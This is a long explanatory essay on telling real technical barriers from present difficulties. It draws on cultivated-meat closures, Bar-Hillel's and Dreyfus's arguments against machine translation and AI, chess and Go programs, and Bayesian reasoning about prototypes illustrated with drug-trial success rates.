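Believer Meats, the company behind the chicken experiment, grew out of the laboratory of Yaakov Nahmias, the paper's senior author, and tried to build at full scale. Il Fatto Alimentare's *Carne coltivata*, which draws on reporting by the *Guardian*, says the company raised about $387 million and built a plant in Wilson, North Carolina, with a planned capacity of 12,000 tons a year. In mid-2023, all authorized US producers together were making a few hundred kilograms a week, so the plan was to increase US output about a thousandfold in one step. At the productivity in the 2024 paper, the plant would have needed about 280,000 liters of tanks.

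Believer closed in late 2025 without selling a single portion, after failing to find $22 million to pay a creditor. Its American plant has been in receivership since February 2026. Il Fatto Alimentare blames the decision to build a giant factory around a process that nobody had demonstrated at that scale. That explanation is plausible, but the plant never produced the figures needed to test it, so its closure doesn't show what the meat would have cost.

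Other closures are just as hard to interpret. The Dutch company Meatable shut down within days of Believer. In 2021 one of its founders had said its products would have to be widely available in shops by 2025, but it never sold any. De Ondernemer's *Delftse kweekvleesbelofte Meatable stopt* reports that Agronomics, a British investor and major shareholder, said the technology had worked but the timing and capital had been wrong. The European Union had still not approved cultivated meat for sale, so Meatable had no home market, whatever its costs. In January 2026, Avant Proteins, a cultivated-fish company, announced that it was winding up its Singapore business. The Straits Times' *Singapore lab-grown seafood firm Avant Proteins winding up* adds that Eat Just had earlier paused production there.

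Supporters of the industry put much of the blame on slow approvals. Wilkins reports this view in *Lab Grown Meat Is Failing For One Key Reason, Analyst Claims*, but also quotes the head of a company that provides pilot facilities, who said that even producers with approval for restaurants can't make enough to supply ordinary shops at an acceptable cost. Approval and production cost are separate constraints, and a company can fail on either. Demand may be a third, since Il Fatto Alimentare cites a survey in which almost 60 percent of Americans said they were unlikely to buy cultivated meat. The drawing in step 1 should therefore continue past the factory to the customer.

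Investors have mostly withdrawn. According to The Week, cultivated meat and seafood companies attracted just $74 million in 2025. But the Dutch company Mosa Meat, which grew out of Post's work on the burger, recently raised €15 million, and the Australian company Vow told The Straits Times that its sales had grown thirtyfold. Vow sells unusual meats to restaurants, where customers expect to pay more, so its success shows that a more modest goal has looser constraints, but it is little evidence that cultivated meat can replace ordinary chicken.

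Companies continue to announce low costs. *Nutritional, Ethical and Ecological Aspects of Cultured Meat*, a review from March 2026, reports that the French company Gourmey projects meat at $3.43 per pound, using a medium that costs about 20 cents per liter. It also reports that a portion of cultivated chicken costs $23 in Singapore. Neither number establishes the cost of production, because the first is a forecast and restaurants offer such dishes partly for promotion.

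### How the procedure goes wrong

An evaluator can do every calculation correctly and still leave out a constraint. Rethink Priorities' *cultured meat a comparison of techno economic analyses* lists 2020 estimates by Risner and colleagues as low as $1.95 per kilogram. *Environmental Impacts of Cultured Meat* later pointed out that Risner and colleagues had used glucose consumption alone to calculate how much medium the cells would need. Cells can run out of amino acids while they still have plenty of sugar, so this method can badly underestimate the medium required. Writing a separate balance for each ingredient would have exposed the gap. Humbird also left out buffers and mineral salts, though he described these as cheap.

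Another mistake is to treat the limit of one design as the limit of the method. Humbird's perfusion tanks hold 2,000 liters because two of the largest filters of one type could serve no more than that. Nahmias's laboratory uses a different filter arrangement and claims that it will work with tanks of up to 25,000 liters. If so, much of the extra cost of perfusion disappears. Even Humbird's limit on density may be less firm than it looks. He calculated that freely floating cells can't usefully exceed about 258 grams per liter, because the liquid thickens sharply beyond that. Pasitka and colleagues report 430 grams per liter. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since a wet weight can include liquid trapped between the cells, but the difference is large enough that nobody should call 258 a hard constraint without checking.

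Evaluators also go wrong by assuming that today's prices will hold. When Humbird wrote, a laboratory paid about $29,000 per milligram for the growth factor TGF-β from a catalog. If the industry needed 1.3 kilograms a year, Humbird's lowest estimate, that price would add about $377 to each kilogram of meat. The price he projected for that quantity would add 31 cents. Someone who used the catalog price would have concluded that TGF-β makes cultivated meat impossible, when the real difficulty is the cost of ordinary amino acids.

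The opposite mistake is to assume whatever price the project needs. Humbird's curves avoid both mistakes by linking each price to the quantity sold, but they cover products that companies already make. A new grade of amino acid designed for meat could cost more or less than the curve predicts, so his $37 estimate could be several dollars too high or too low.

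## Testing whether a claimed barrier is real

The first-step fallacy is to assume that a method will go on working because it has worked so far. People can also make the opposite mistake of treating a present difficulty as a permanent limit, because they assume that when one method fails, all the others will fail too. Someone who concluded from laboratory catalog prices that cultivated meat would always be too expensive would have made this mistake, as would someone who concluded from the weight of steam engines that people would never fly.

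Four questions help to tell a real barrier from a present difficulty:

1. Does the barrier apply to the goal, or only to one method of reaching it?
2. Has anyone proved it, or have people only failed to get past it so far?
3. Which premise of the argument could a new method escape?
4. Has the person making the claim named a result that would refute it?

Most arguments for a barrier claim that every way of reaching the goal requires something nobody can do, and conclude that nobody can reach the goal. People usually support this claim by going through the methods they know, so their argument covers only those methods, even if they state the conclusion about the goal. A proof can have the same weakness, since it holds only where its assumptions do. It also matters whether skeptics have said what would refute their claim, because those who haven't can dismiss each new success as the wrong kind.

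### Rockets in a vacuum and perpetual motion

On January 13, 1920, a *New York Times* editorial ridiculed Goddard's idea of sending a rocket to the Moon. It claimed that a rocket needs something better than a vacuum to push against, and that Goddard seemed not to know high-school physics. The writer had misapplied the law of action and reaction, but appealing to it made the objection look like a hard constraint. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and the derivation of the rocket equation involves only the rocket and the gas it throws out. Goddard had already tested this for his 1919 paper by firing steel chambers in a tank with most of the air pumped out, and they worked at least as well as in the open. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon.

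The barrier to perpetual motion has held. A perpetual-motion machine would repeat the same cycle forever and do useful work without any supply of energy. At the end of each cycle its parts are back where they started, so it holds as much energy as before. Because energy is conserved, the work it does in a cycle must equal the energy it takes in, which is zero. This is true whether the machine uses weights, magnets or water wheels, so the barrier applies to the goal, not just to particular designs. A new design could escape it only if energy were not conserved. A single machine that gave out more energy than it took in would refute the barrier.

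The Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, about seventy years before physicists established the conservation of energy as a general law. It relied on the mechanics of the day and a long record of failed inventions, and it was right. So a barrier that people have observed but can't yet derive from a general law may still be real. But a record of failure is weak evidence about methods unlike the ones that failed, while the conservation of energy applies to every method.

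### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's argument against machine translation was much more careful than the newspaper's against rockets. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure without thinking. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

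Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that anyone who sees enough of the words around an ambiguous word can work out its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. Little John's story doesn't mention that toy boxes are bigger than fountain pens and smaller than playpens. Bar-Hillel made a similar point about programs that would use a thesaurus to match related words. Such a program could correctly interpret "pen" as a writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand". But it would interpret "pen" the same way in "The inkstand was in the pen", because the neighboring words are the same.

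His argument runs as follows:

1. To translate well, a machine must choose the right meaning of each ambiguous word.
2. In some sentences, only knowledge of the world settles the meaning.
3. A machine can have this knowledge only if people give it a "universal encyclopedia" and a way to draw the right inferences.
4. Nobody can give it these.
5. Therefore the machine will get some sentences wrong, and a human editor will have to correct its work.

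Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually objected to step 4 and asked why nobody could put the facts into the machine. He called the idea "utterly chimerical", because people in a sense know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. This example supports him only weakly, since a simple rule of arithmetic generates all of those facts, and he allowed that a machine might apply such a rule. His better point was that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

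He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. He thought an occasional one was enough to support his argument, because anyone who claimed to match the quality of a qualified human translator would still need an editor.

Bar-Hillel also explained why the remaining work looked small. Suppose a program has translated all but four words of a twenty-word Russian sentence, and each of those four has three possible English translations. Somebody still has to choose among 81 versions of the sentence, but because there were thousands before, the program seems to have done nearly everything. He called this a case of the "80% fallacy", a name other researchers had used for a similar mistake. He expected the last 20 percent to take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few percent to be impossible.

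### Masterman's reply

Margaret Masterman, a philosopher at the Cambridge Language Research Unit in England, answered an earlier version of the argument in *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (1959). She began by reporting that English speakers who heard Bar-Hillel's example sentence did not understand it. She thought he had made a trick sentence by reversing a common one, "The pen is in the box", and she could not find a reversal of this kind in any real text.

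She then set conditions for a fair counterexample. It should come from a real text, with at least a page of context, and ordinary speakers should be able to understand it. It should also show an inconsistency in a translation method, not just something the method lacked. Her own candidate was the first paragraph of Caesar's *Gallic War*, because no existing program could handle its unusual word order and missing words. She reported that she could analyze the paragraph surprisingly well using punched cards and a thesaurus made for the purpose.

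These conditions would help show how much the problem matters in practice, which Bar-Hillel had admitted he didn't know. But they don't answer his main point, because it requires only that some sentences depend on world knowledge, and clearer examples than his are easy to write.

Another of Masterman's objections is stronger. She complained that Bar-Hillel ignored the places where competent human translators fail, and she invited readers to try translating "he shot the wrong woman" into French. If qualified translators also make mistakes, a machine that makes some may still be as good as they are, so step 5 of the argument does not show that the machine's work is worse than theirs.

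Masterman also looked for a premise in Bar-Hillel's argument that a new method might avoid. In her view, he assumed that everyone working on translation had to share his philosophy of language, which she associated with the logician Rudolf Carnap. Her group drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, in which the meaning of a word depends on how people use it. She was right that the argument depended on an assumption about method, although her thesaurus was not the method that eventually succeeded.

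### The claim after thirty-five years

In June 1995, at a symposium in Israel, the Canadian researcher Elliott Macklovitch proposed settling whether Bar-Hillel had been right about fully automatic translation. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, distinguishes two readings of Bar-Hillel's claim. On the narrow reading, the machine translation projects of 1960 could not achieve their goal, because a process is not fully automatic if even one sentence needs an editor. On the broad reading, nobody would ever achieve it. Bar-Hillel made clear in 1962 that he meant the broad reading, when he wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

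Macklovitch defended both readings, though he was less sure that nobody would ever succeed. He knew of no estimate that gave machine translation more than 5 percent of the world market, and thought even that was generous. Machine translation competed with human translators only in very narrow subjects or where customers accepted poor quality. Programs that reasoned about the world worked only in toy domains. He concluded that the field was at the same impasse as in the early 1960s.

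This was good evidence about the methods of 1995, but it couldn't show what other methods would do. Bar-Hillel had written in 1962 that the field was unlikely to escape its impasse "without a radical change in the whole approach". Macklovitch looked for such a change and mentioned statistical translation, in which a program learns from large collections of existing translations. He mostly discounted it because its goal was still fully automatic translation. But a radically different method can achieve an old goal, as later systems that also learned from text did.

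Sergei Nirenburg, who spoke at the same symposium, came closer to seeing this. In *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (1996), he accepted that nobody can build a complete database of world knowledge, but argued that an incomplete one can still be useful because a translation program needs only the facts that bear on the texts it receives. He also pointed out that the best chess programs knew little about strategy but played as well as grandmasters. If statistical methods succeeded, he wrote, rule-based translation might lose out the way chess programs that tried to use more knowledge had. He still expected the open-endedness of language to stop statistical methods eventually.

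### Machine translation in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence comes from an annual contest for translation systems, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The organizers made the test harder because systems had improved so much. For news, speech and social media posts, they used a program to estimate how hard each text was to translate and kept the hardest. They favored recent texts, which the systems were less likely to have seen in training. People then judged the translations in 15 language pairs, mostly by marking errors.

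Human translations were in the top-ranked group in only six of the 15 language pairs. In the other nine, judges ranked at least one machine translation above the human one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 pairs. Literary texts were the easiest for the systems, and speech was the hardest, probably because of errors in the automatic transcripts.

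These rankings depend on the judges, who often disagree. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between human annotators varies widely with the language pair, the type of text and the marking scheme, and can be low. Automatic scoring is not a safe substitute for human judges. Kocmi and colleagues found that the system with the best automatic scores in all but one language pair did considerably worse when people judged it. The human translations in the contest are also the work of particular translators, so they don't show the best that people can do.

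In special tests, even the best systems still had trouble with nonstandard writing, technical terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Bar-Hillel expected his problem sentences to be rare in scientific writing, but such writing has other difficulties. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), about a contest on scientific texts in English and Turkish, reports that models were still well behind human experts at following expert terminology.

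*Language models imply world models* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, describes trying Bar-Hillel's original sentence on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Asked what "pen" means in "the box was in the pen", Claude answered that it was probably a playpen or an animal pen, because a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. The blogger realized that Bar-Hillel's article was presumably in Claude's training data, so this could be the kind of trick that fails on the next example.

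The blogger therefore made up another question, "what suit was the king", and Claude took "suit" to mean the suit of a playing card. For "what color is the king" it suggested a chess piece. When he added that the sentence was a translation from German, it went back to the playing card, because German card players call a suit *Farbe*, or color. It also made mistakes, such as suggesting that "suit" might be a misspelling of "soot", which he thought the grammar ruled out. This was one conversation about meanings, not a test of translation, but Claude adjusted its answers to changes in context that nobody had written rules for.

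### Which premise failed

The premise that failed is step 3, that a machine can have world knowledge only if people supply it as a list of facts with rules for using them. Current systems learn from enormous amounts of text. Text about boxes, pens and playpens contains a great deal of evidence about their sizes and uses, and training adjusts the system's internal numbers until they reflect some of it. Bar-Hillel was right that the story about Little John doesn't contain the necessary facts, but he didn't consider a machine that could learn them from other texts.

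Bar-Hillel's prediction was about what a program could determine, and he compared the quality of its output with a human translator's. His claim can therefore be tested without settling whether such a system understands what a pen is, which researchers still dispute. The comparison also made the claim unusually easy to test, because he had named a result that would refute it. On the evidence of 2025, machines have achieved that result for many languages and types of text.

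Bar-Hillel said that no *imaginable* program could do this, so he meant the barrier to apply to the goal. But his argument was that nobody had a serious proposal, which is evidence only about the methods people had thought of. He was more careful in a passage that Nirenburg quotes, where he wrote that a machine would stop wherever it had to understand the text, then added that he meant present machines and that the situation might change before long.

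Much of his argument still holds. By 1995 most researchers had accepted that good translation requires knowledge of the world, and language models translate well partly because they have absorbed so much of it. He was right that the methods of 1960 would not produce high-quality translation in the foreseeable future and that success would take a radically different approach. His warning about output that reads well but is wrong also still applies, for example when a program gives a word its usual chemical meaning in a paper that uses it in another sense.

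### Dreyfus's four areas

Bar-Hillel was concerned with translation, but Dreyfus claimed a barrier for much of human intelligence. In 1965, he divided intelligent activity into four areas and predicted how far digital computers would get in each. The last column of the table gives some later results.

| Area | His examples | His forecast | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic: meaning and context don't matter | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Programs did these early |
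| II. Non-formal: meaning depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles, translating natural language, recognizing varied and distorted patterns | Out of reach | Language models rank above human translators in many tests |
| III. Simple formal: fixed rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable | In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play in checkers ends in a draw |
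| IV. Complex formal: fixed rules, but too many possibilities to calculate | Chess, Go, proofs in harder mathematics | Possible only to a small extent | Programs beat top players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 |

Dreyfus thought that researchers had succeeded in areas I and III and wrongly expected the same methods to work in the other two. He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that staying optimistic "borders on self-delusion".

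His argument about area II resembles Bar-Hillel's. Someone who bets on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarreled with the owner. A program that checked every possible factor would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the one that mattered. He thought people keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention without listing them.

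He also thought that interpreting language was circular, because the meaning of a word depends on its context, and the context consists of other words whose meanings depend on theirs. A computer that needed a definite meaning for each word would first have to settle the meanings of all the other words.

### Why he thought chess was limited

A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position. A program that looks ahead *n* moves, counting each side's moves separately, therefore has about 30ⁿ sequences to consider. This is 729 million for six moves and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for twelve. Dreyfus admitted that this was only a practical objection, since a large enough computer could in principle calculate every possible game.

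Chess programmers could avoid the explosion of possible moves by using heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves and judging positions. Dreyfus argued that heuristics introduce a limit in principle. The program needs a definition of "danger", for instance. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, and whether capturing it would allow a forced checkmate. But to judge these factors, the program must know which other pieces are in danger. It would therefore go around in a loop unless it used a simpler definition, which would make it play badly.

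Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows what is wrong with this dilemma. It examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, checking every sequence of twelve moves would take 84 years. But a program can skip many of these sequences without changing its answer. Once it finds that a move allows a damaging reply, it doesn't need to check whether another reply is even worse. With the best possible ordering of moves, this technique reduces the number of sequences from 30¹² to about 2 × 30⁶, which could be checked at the same speed in about seven seconds.

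In practice the ordering is never perfect, and Deep Blue searched some lines much more deeply than others. But the calculation shows that the growth law Dreyfus relied on was specific to one way of searching. Deep Blue could also use an imperfect score for each position instead of a complete definition of danger, because it searched far enough ahead to find many of the captures and checkmates.

Go was harder. A player typically has around 250 moves to choose from, so there are more than 200 trillion possible sequences of six moves. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. It combined search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from games it played against itself. One network suggested promising moves, and another estimated each side's chance of winning. Nobody had to define danger for the networks, and they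 didn't get into a loop, because each calculated its answer directly from the board.

In his 1965 table, Dreyfus wrote that chess and Go required "global intuition and detailed counting out". This is a fair description of how AlphaGo played. Dreyfus expected a person to supply the intuition by choosing where to look while the computer did the counting, but AlphaGo did both on digital hardware.

By 1974, Dreyfus himself thought that exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider was a poor reason for pessimism about AI. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he discussed the mathematician James Lighthill, who had written a critical report on AI for a British research council and blamed many failures on this growth. Dreyfus wrote that Lighthill was open to the objection that heuristic programs might soon reduce the number of possibilities. Dreyfus thought his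 own account was better because he could explain why programs failed where they did.

### Papert's reply and the chess game

Papert had raised several of these objections in 1968 in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He thought Dreyfus's most serious mistake was to conclude from the failure of one algorithm that the problem had no solution. He also objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers, joking that Dreyfus recognized no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Even if the existing machines had reached their limit, one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better.

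Papert also denied that checkers and chess belonged in different areas. He put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess. Twenty moves of checkers already allow about 8 × 10¹⁶ sequences, so no computer could follow every line of play to the end in that game either. The games differed in degree, and Dreyfus had not shown that this difference put a boundary between them.

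Papert found another problem in Dreyfus's argument about the horse race. Dreyfus had said that a machine that ignored possibly relevant facts would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. But any person will sometimes do worse than another person, or even a machine. Dreyfus was comparing real machines with a human who never misses anything, which Papert called the "superhuman human fallacy". Bar-Hillel had similarly compared them with a translator who never makes a mistake.

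Before he wrote this, Papert had arranged the game at MIT that Dreyfus lost to Greenblatt's chess program. A computing newsletter printed the game with a single comment, Dreyfus's statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. He was right about what the sentence said, but he had used the poor quality of those programs as evidence that the boundary was near. A program good enough to beat him weakened that evidence, though it couldn't show how much better programs would become.

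Dreyfus had predicted no "significant developments" in area IV without a new kind of computer, but he had given no standard for what counted as significant. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program qualified. If it did, the prediction had already failed. If it didn't, because the program was not world champion, then Dreyfus was denying only that machines would surpass people, and ordinary researchers were not deluded in hoping for less.

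Dreyfus did much better on area II, where he made a claim that anyone can check against what digital computers later did. Paul Armer, who proposed the continuum of intelligence, had asked skeptics to name a clearly defined task that only humans could then do but that machines might one day manage. Dreyfus offered the activities in area II and added in a footnote that machines able to do them "could not be digital computers".

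### Two verdicts on Dreyfus

Dreyfus's defenders can argue that he was right about programs that follow explicit rules. In his 1974 letter, he wrote that programs succeeded when only a few clearly defined facts mattered, as in checkers, and failed when almost anything might matter, as in children's stories. This pattern lasted as long as researchers tried to write down common sense, and the systems that now translate well did not get their knowledge that way.

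But Dreyfus made a broader claim, that digital computers could not do these things at all. Current language models run on digital computers, which carry out discrete, definite operations on numbers. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, conclude that the models' performance in translation calls Dreyfus's criticism into question, at least if judged by behavior.

The mistake was to assume that a machine with definite basic operations must also treat word meanings as definite. In a language model, each word starts as a list of numbers. The model calculates how strongly each word bears on the others, uses these weights to mix information from the surrounding words into the list, and repeats this many times. Each step is an exact calculation, yet the numbers for "pen" and "box" can change together. The circle that Dreyfus described doesn't arise, because neither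 word needs a final meaning before the other has one.

Centrone and colleagues connect this success with Wittgenstein's view that meaning lies in use, since such systems learn from how people use words. Dreyfus had also appealed to Wittgenstein, to argue that nobody could reduce human understanding to separate facts. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that a digital computer can't learn to use words well.

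Dreyfus understood why the programs of his time were failing, but he was wrong about the limits of digital computers. It is fair to judge him by his published claim about those limits, because he named the tasks that would refute it, and the claim was wrong about translation, chess and Go. The objection that the systems doing these tasks do not really understand anything proposes a different barrier, and a defender who raises it would need to name a result that would refute it.

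### Who has to prove what

Feigenbaum and Feldman thought it was enough that nobody had proved an insurmountable hurdle existed. Dreyfus came close to making the opposite demand in The New York Review of Books, in a reply to a review by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. He conceded that a list of past failures does not prove that intelligent machines are impossible, and denied ever offering a proof. But he said optimists could not dismiss his claim that "computers can't be clever" until they showed how computers could either ignore or represent the human context.

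Williams apologized for overlooking the denial, but replied that it was now very unclear how much Dreyfus was trying to show. The complaint is reasonable, because evidence that nobody has yet shown how to do something with a computer does not establish that computers can't do it.

When neither side has a proof, someone who predicts that a method will reach the goal needs evidence, and so does someone who predicts that no method ever will, while someone who says "I don't know" has no prediction to defend.

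Naming a specific obstacle gives the other side something to answer. After Bar-Hillel produced his sentence, optimists could no longer just say that no barrier was known. They had to explain how a machine would choose the right meaning, or show that such sentences were too rare to matter. Once machines could choose correctly in new examples, skeptics had to find a different obstacle.

How much proof to demand also depends on the decision. Masterman complained that Bar-Hillel was urging sponsors to stop paying for research on high-quality machine translation. A sponsor in 1960 who needed usable translations within five years had good reason to take his advice and pay for a machine with a human editor, because the optimists were asking for money without a method for translating the hard sentences. A sponsor who wanted to abandon the goal for good needed a much stronger argument, one that covered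 methods nobody had invented yet. The conservation of energy gives patent examiners such an argument against perpetual-motion machines, but Bar-Hillel could point only to the failure of the methods he knew.

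## Deciding how far a prototype should raise the odds

People who fund research usually have to decide before optimists or skeptics have proved anything. They need to estimate how likely a technology is to succeed, and to know how much a prototype should change that estimate. This depends mostly on how likely the prototype was to work beforehand.

### How one success changes a forecast

Let S stand for final success and D for the demonstration, and suppose nobody can achieve S without achieving D. A company can't build an airliner, for instance, without an engine that runs. Every possible future that includes S then also includes D, so the probability that both happen is simply P(S). By definition, the probability of S given D is the probability of both divided by the probability of D. So

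P(S given D) = P(S) / P(D)

Two demonstrations might look the same to an audience but raise a project's odds by very different amounts. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of success. If its demonstration was 95 percent likely to work, seeing it work raises the project's chance to 10.5 percent. If the demonstration was only 25 percent likely to work, seeing it work raises the project's chance to 40 percent.

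P(D) also depends on what a person knows. The Georgetown team had tested its Russian sentences by hand before running them on the computer in 1954. Anyone who knew this would have been almost certain of a correct printout and would have learned little from it. A reporter who doubted that a computer could follow such rules had more to learn.

The formula fails if people can reach the goal without D, as they did with machine translation, which eventually succeeded by methods that owed nothing to the 1954 program. The general rule is Bayes's theorem:

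P(S given D) = P(D given S) × P(S) / [P(D given S) × P(S) + P(D given not S) × P(not S)]

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of success after a demonstration equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the demonstration if the project will succeed divided by its probability if the project will fail. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9. Among projects like it, 80 percent of those that eventually succeed produce a working prototype of this kind, and so do 40 percent of those that fail. The ratio is 2, so a working prototype raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. If the prototype doesn't work, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.6, and the chance drops to about 4 percent. Some chance remains because 20 percent of successful projects never produce such a prototype.

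A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. A ratio below 1 makes the demonstration evidence against success, which can happen even when the machine is real and works. A team whose program could translate any text would probably let visitors supply their own. The demonstrators at Teddington in 1961 refused every request to do so, and their demonstration, even with its excellent translations, may have been more likely to come from a program that would fail than from one that would succeed.

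### Five independent requirements

Most projects have to meet several requirements. Suppose there are five, with chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and that they are independent, so that meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting another. The chance of meeting all five is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.151

The next table gives the chance of final success after the team has met just one requirement.

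| Chance of meeting the requirement | Chance of final success once the team has met it |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.168 |
| 0.8 | 0.189 |
| 0.7 | 0.216 |
| 0.6 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 0.302 |

Meeting the hardest requirement doubles the estimated chance of success, while meeting the easiest hardly changes it. A team that has met the three easiest of its five requirements has a 0.300 chance of final success, slightly less than a team that has met only the hardest, even though it can truthfully report that it has finished three-fifths of its list. These figures illustrate Bar-Hillel's complaint about the early years of machine translation.

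### Stages that depend on the same cause

Requirements are often not independent. A new drug's results in several tests may all depend on whether its makers have understood the disease, and a machine's results may depend on whether its operating principle is sound.

Suppose a project has to pass five stages and there is a 30 percent chance that its principle is sound. If it is sound, the project passes each stage with probability 0.9, and if not, with probability 0.3. The chance of passing all five is

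0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.3⁵ = 0.179

The chance of passing the first stage is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.48. Dividing 0.179 by 0.48 gives 0.373, so one pass more than doubles the chance of final success. Later passes raise it further:

| Stages passed | Chance that the principle is sound | Chance of final success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.373 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.584 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.753 |
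| 4 | 0.97 | 0.883 |

If the five stages were independent and each had a chance of 0.48, one pass would still multiply the chance of final success by 1 / 0.48, or 2.08, but the chance of passing the next stage would stay at 0.48. When the stages share a cause, that chance rises to 0.64, because the pass is also evidence about the principle. Before any stage is passed, five independent stages at 0.48 give a chance of final success of only 0.025, a seventh of the correct figure. An evaluator who multiplies the stage chances together and ignores the common cause can therefore be far too pessimistic.

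The example shows that a first step can be evidence of eventual success. The forecaster thinks the principle is probably wrong, but still has to double the estimate after one pass. When the goal requires D, the formula raises the estimate after D happens unless D was certain or the goal had no chance to begin with.

A skeptic could better argue that the first stage was too easy. Suppose an unsound principle would pass it with probability 0.9, just as a sound one would, and the other four stages stay as they were. Passing the first stage then leaves the chance that the principle is sound at 30 percent. The chance of final success rises only from 0.182 to 0.203, because the project has one fewer stage to pass. Dreyfus's best argument against the early AI programs was similar. He thought they did the sort of task that symbol-manipulating programs could do whether or not they were on the way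 to human intelligence.

### What passing Phase I is worth

Drug development offers a check on this reasoning because analysts have recorded what happened to thousands of drugs at each stage. Companies normally test a drug on people in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests whether the drug affects a particular disease, and Phase III tests it on larger groups and against other treatments. The company then applies to a regulator for approval.

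*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates for 2014 to 2023. The rates cover 10,954 programs, each for one drug and one disease, and come from a database owned by Chancellor's employer, Citeline. One can calculate how much passing a stage raised a program's chance of success from the share of programs that passed each stage.

| Stage | Share that passed | Chance of approval before the stage | Chance after passing it | Multiplied by |
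|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 2.1 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 14.1% | 50.5% | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 50.5% | 91.8% | 1.8 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.1 |

A successful Phase I trial doubles a drug's chance of approval, but six out of seven drugs that pass Phase I will still fail. Passing Phase II raises the chance by the largest factor because drugs fail most often at that stage.

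According to Chancellor, over 75 percent of drugs passed Phase I in 2006 to 2008, compared with under 40 percent in 2021 to 2023. Companies once used Phase I mainly to check safety in healthy volunteers, but now they increasingly enroll patients and look for early signs that the drug works. By the formula, passing Phase I used to multiply a drug's chance of success by at most 1.3 and now multiplies it by at least 2.5.

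Drugs that pass Phase I have not become more likely to win approval. Analyses of the industry's data put the overall chance of approval at 10.4 percent in 2014, 9.6 percent in 2016, 7.9 percent for 2011 to 2020, and most recently 6.7 percent. For drugs that had already passed Phase I, the chance was 16.2 percent in the 2014 analysis, 15.2 percent in the 2016 analysis and 14.1 percent in the latest. If companies were now stopping mainly hopeless drugs in Phase I, and nothing else had changed, the remaining drugs should do better than before. Chancellor suggests that other things may have changed too, because companies have used up the easier targets, are developing more cancer drugs, and drop drugs that could not compete with those already on sale. The success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

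*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) reports a much higher figure. In records of 21,143 compounds from 2000 to 2015, 66.4 percent of programs passed Phase I and 13.8 percent led to approval. These rates imply that a drug that has passed Phase I has roughly a 21 percent chance of approval, only about 1.5 times its chance before Phase I.

Much of the difference comes from method. The industry's analysts multiply the pass rates they observe at each phase. Wong and colleagues followed each program from start to finish. When their records showed a drug in Phase I and Phase III but not in Phase II, they assumed it had passed Phase II and the record was missing. When they applied the industry's method to their own data, the estimated chance of approval fell from 13.8 to 6.9 percent. Two reasonable methods can therefore produce estimates that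 differ by a factor of two from the same data, even in a field with better records than almost any other.

A drug doesn't always have to pass every phase. Wong and colleagues mention that Biogen skipped Phase II for its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because the Phase I results were so encouraging. Where companies can skip a stage, an evaluator needs the general form of the rule.

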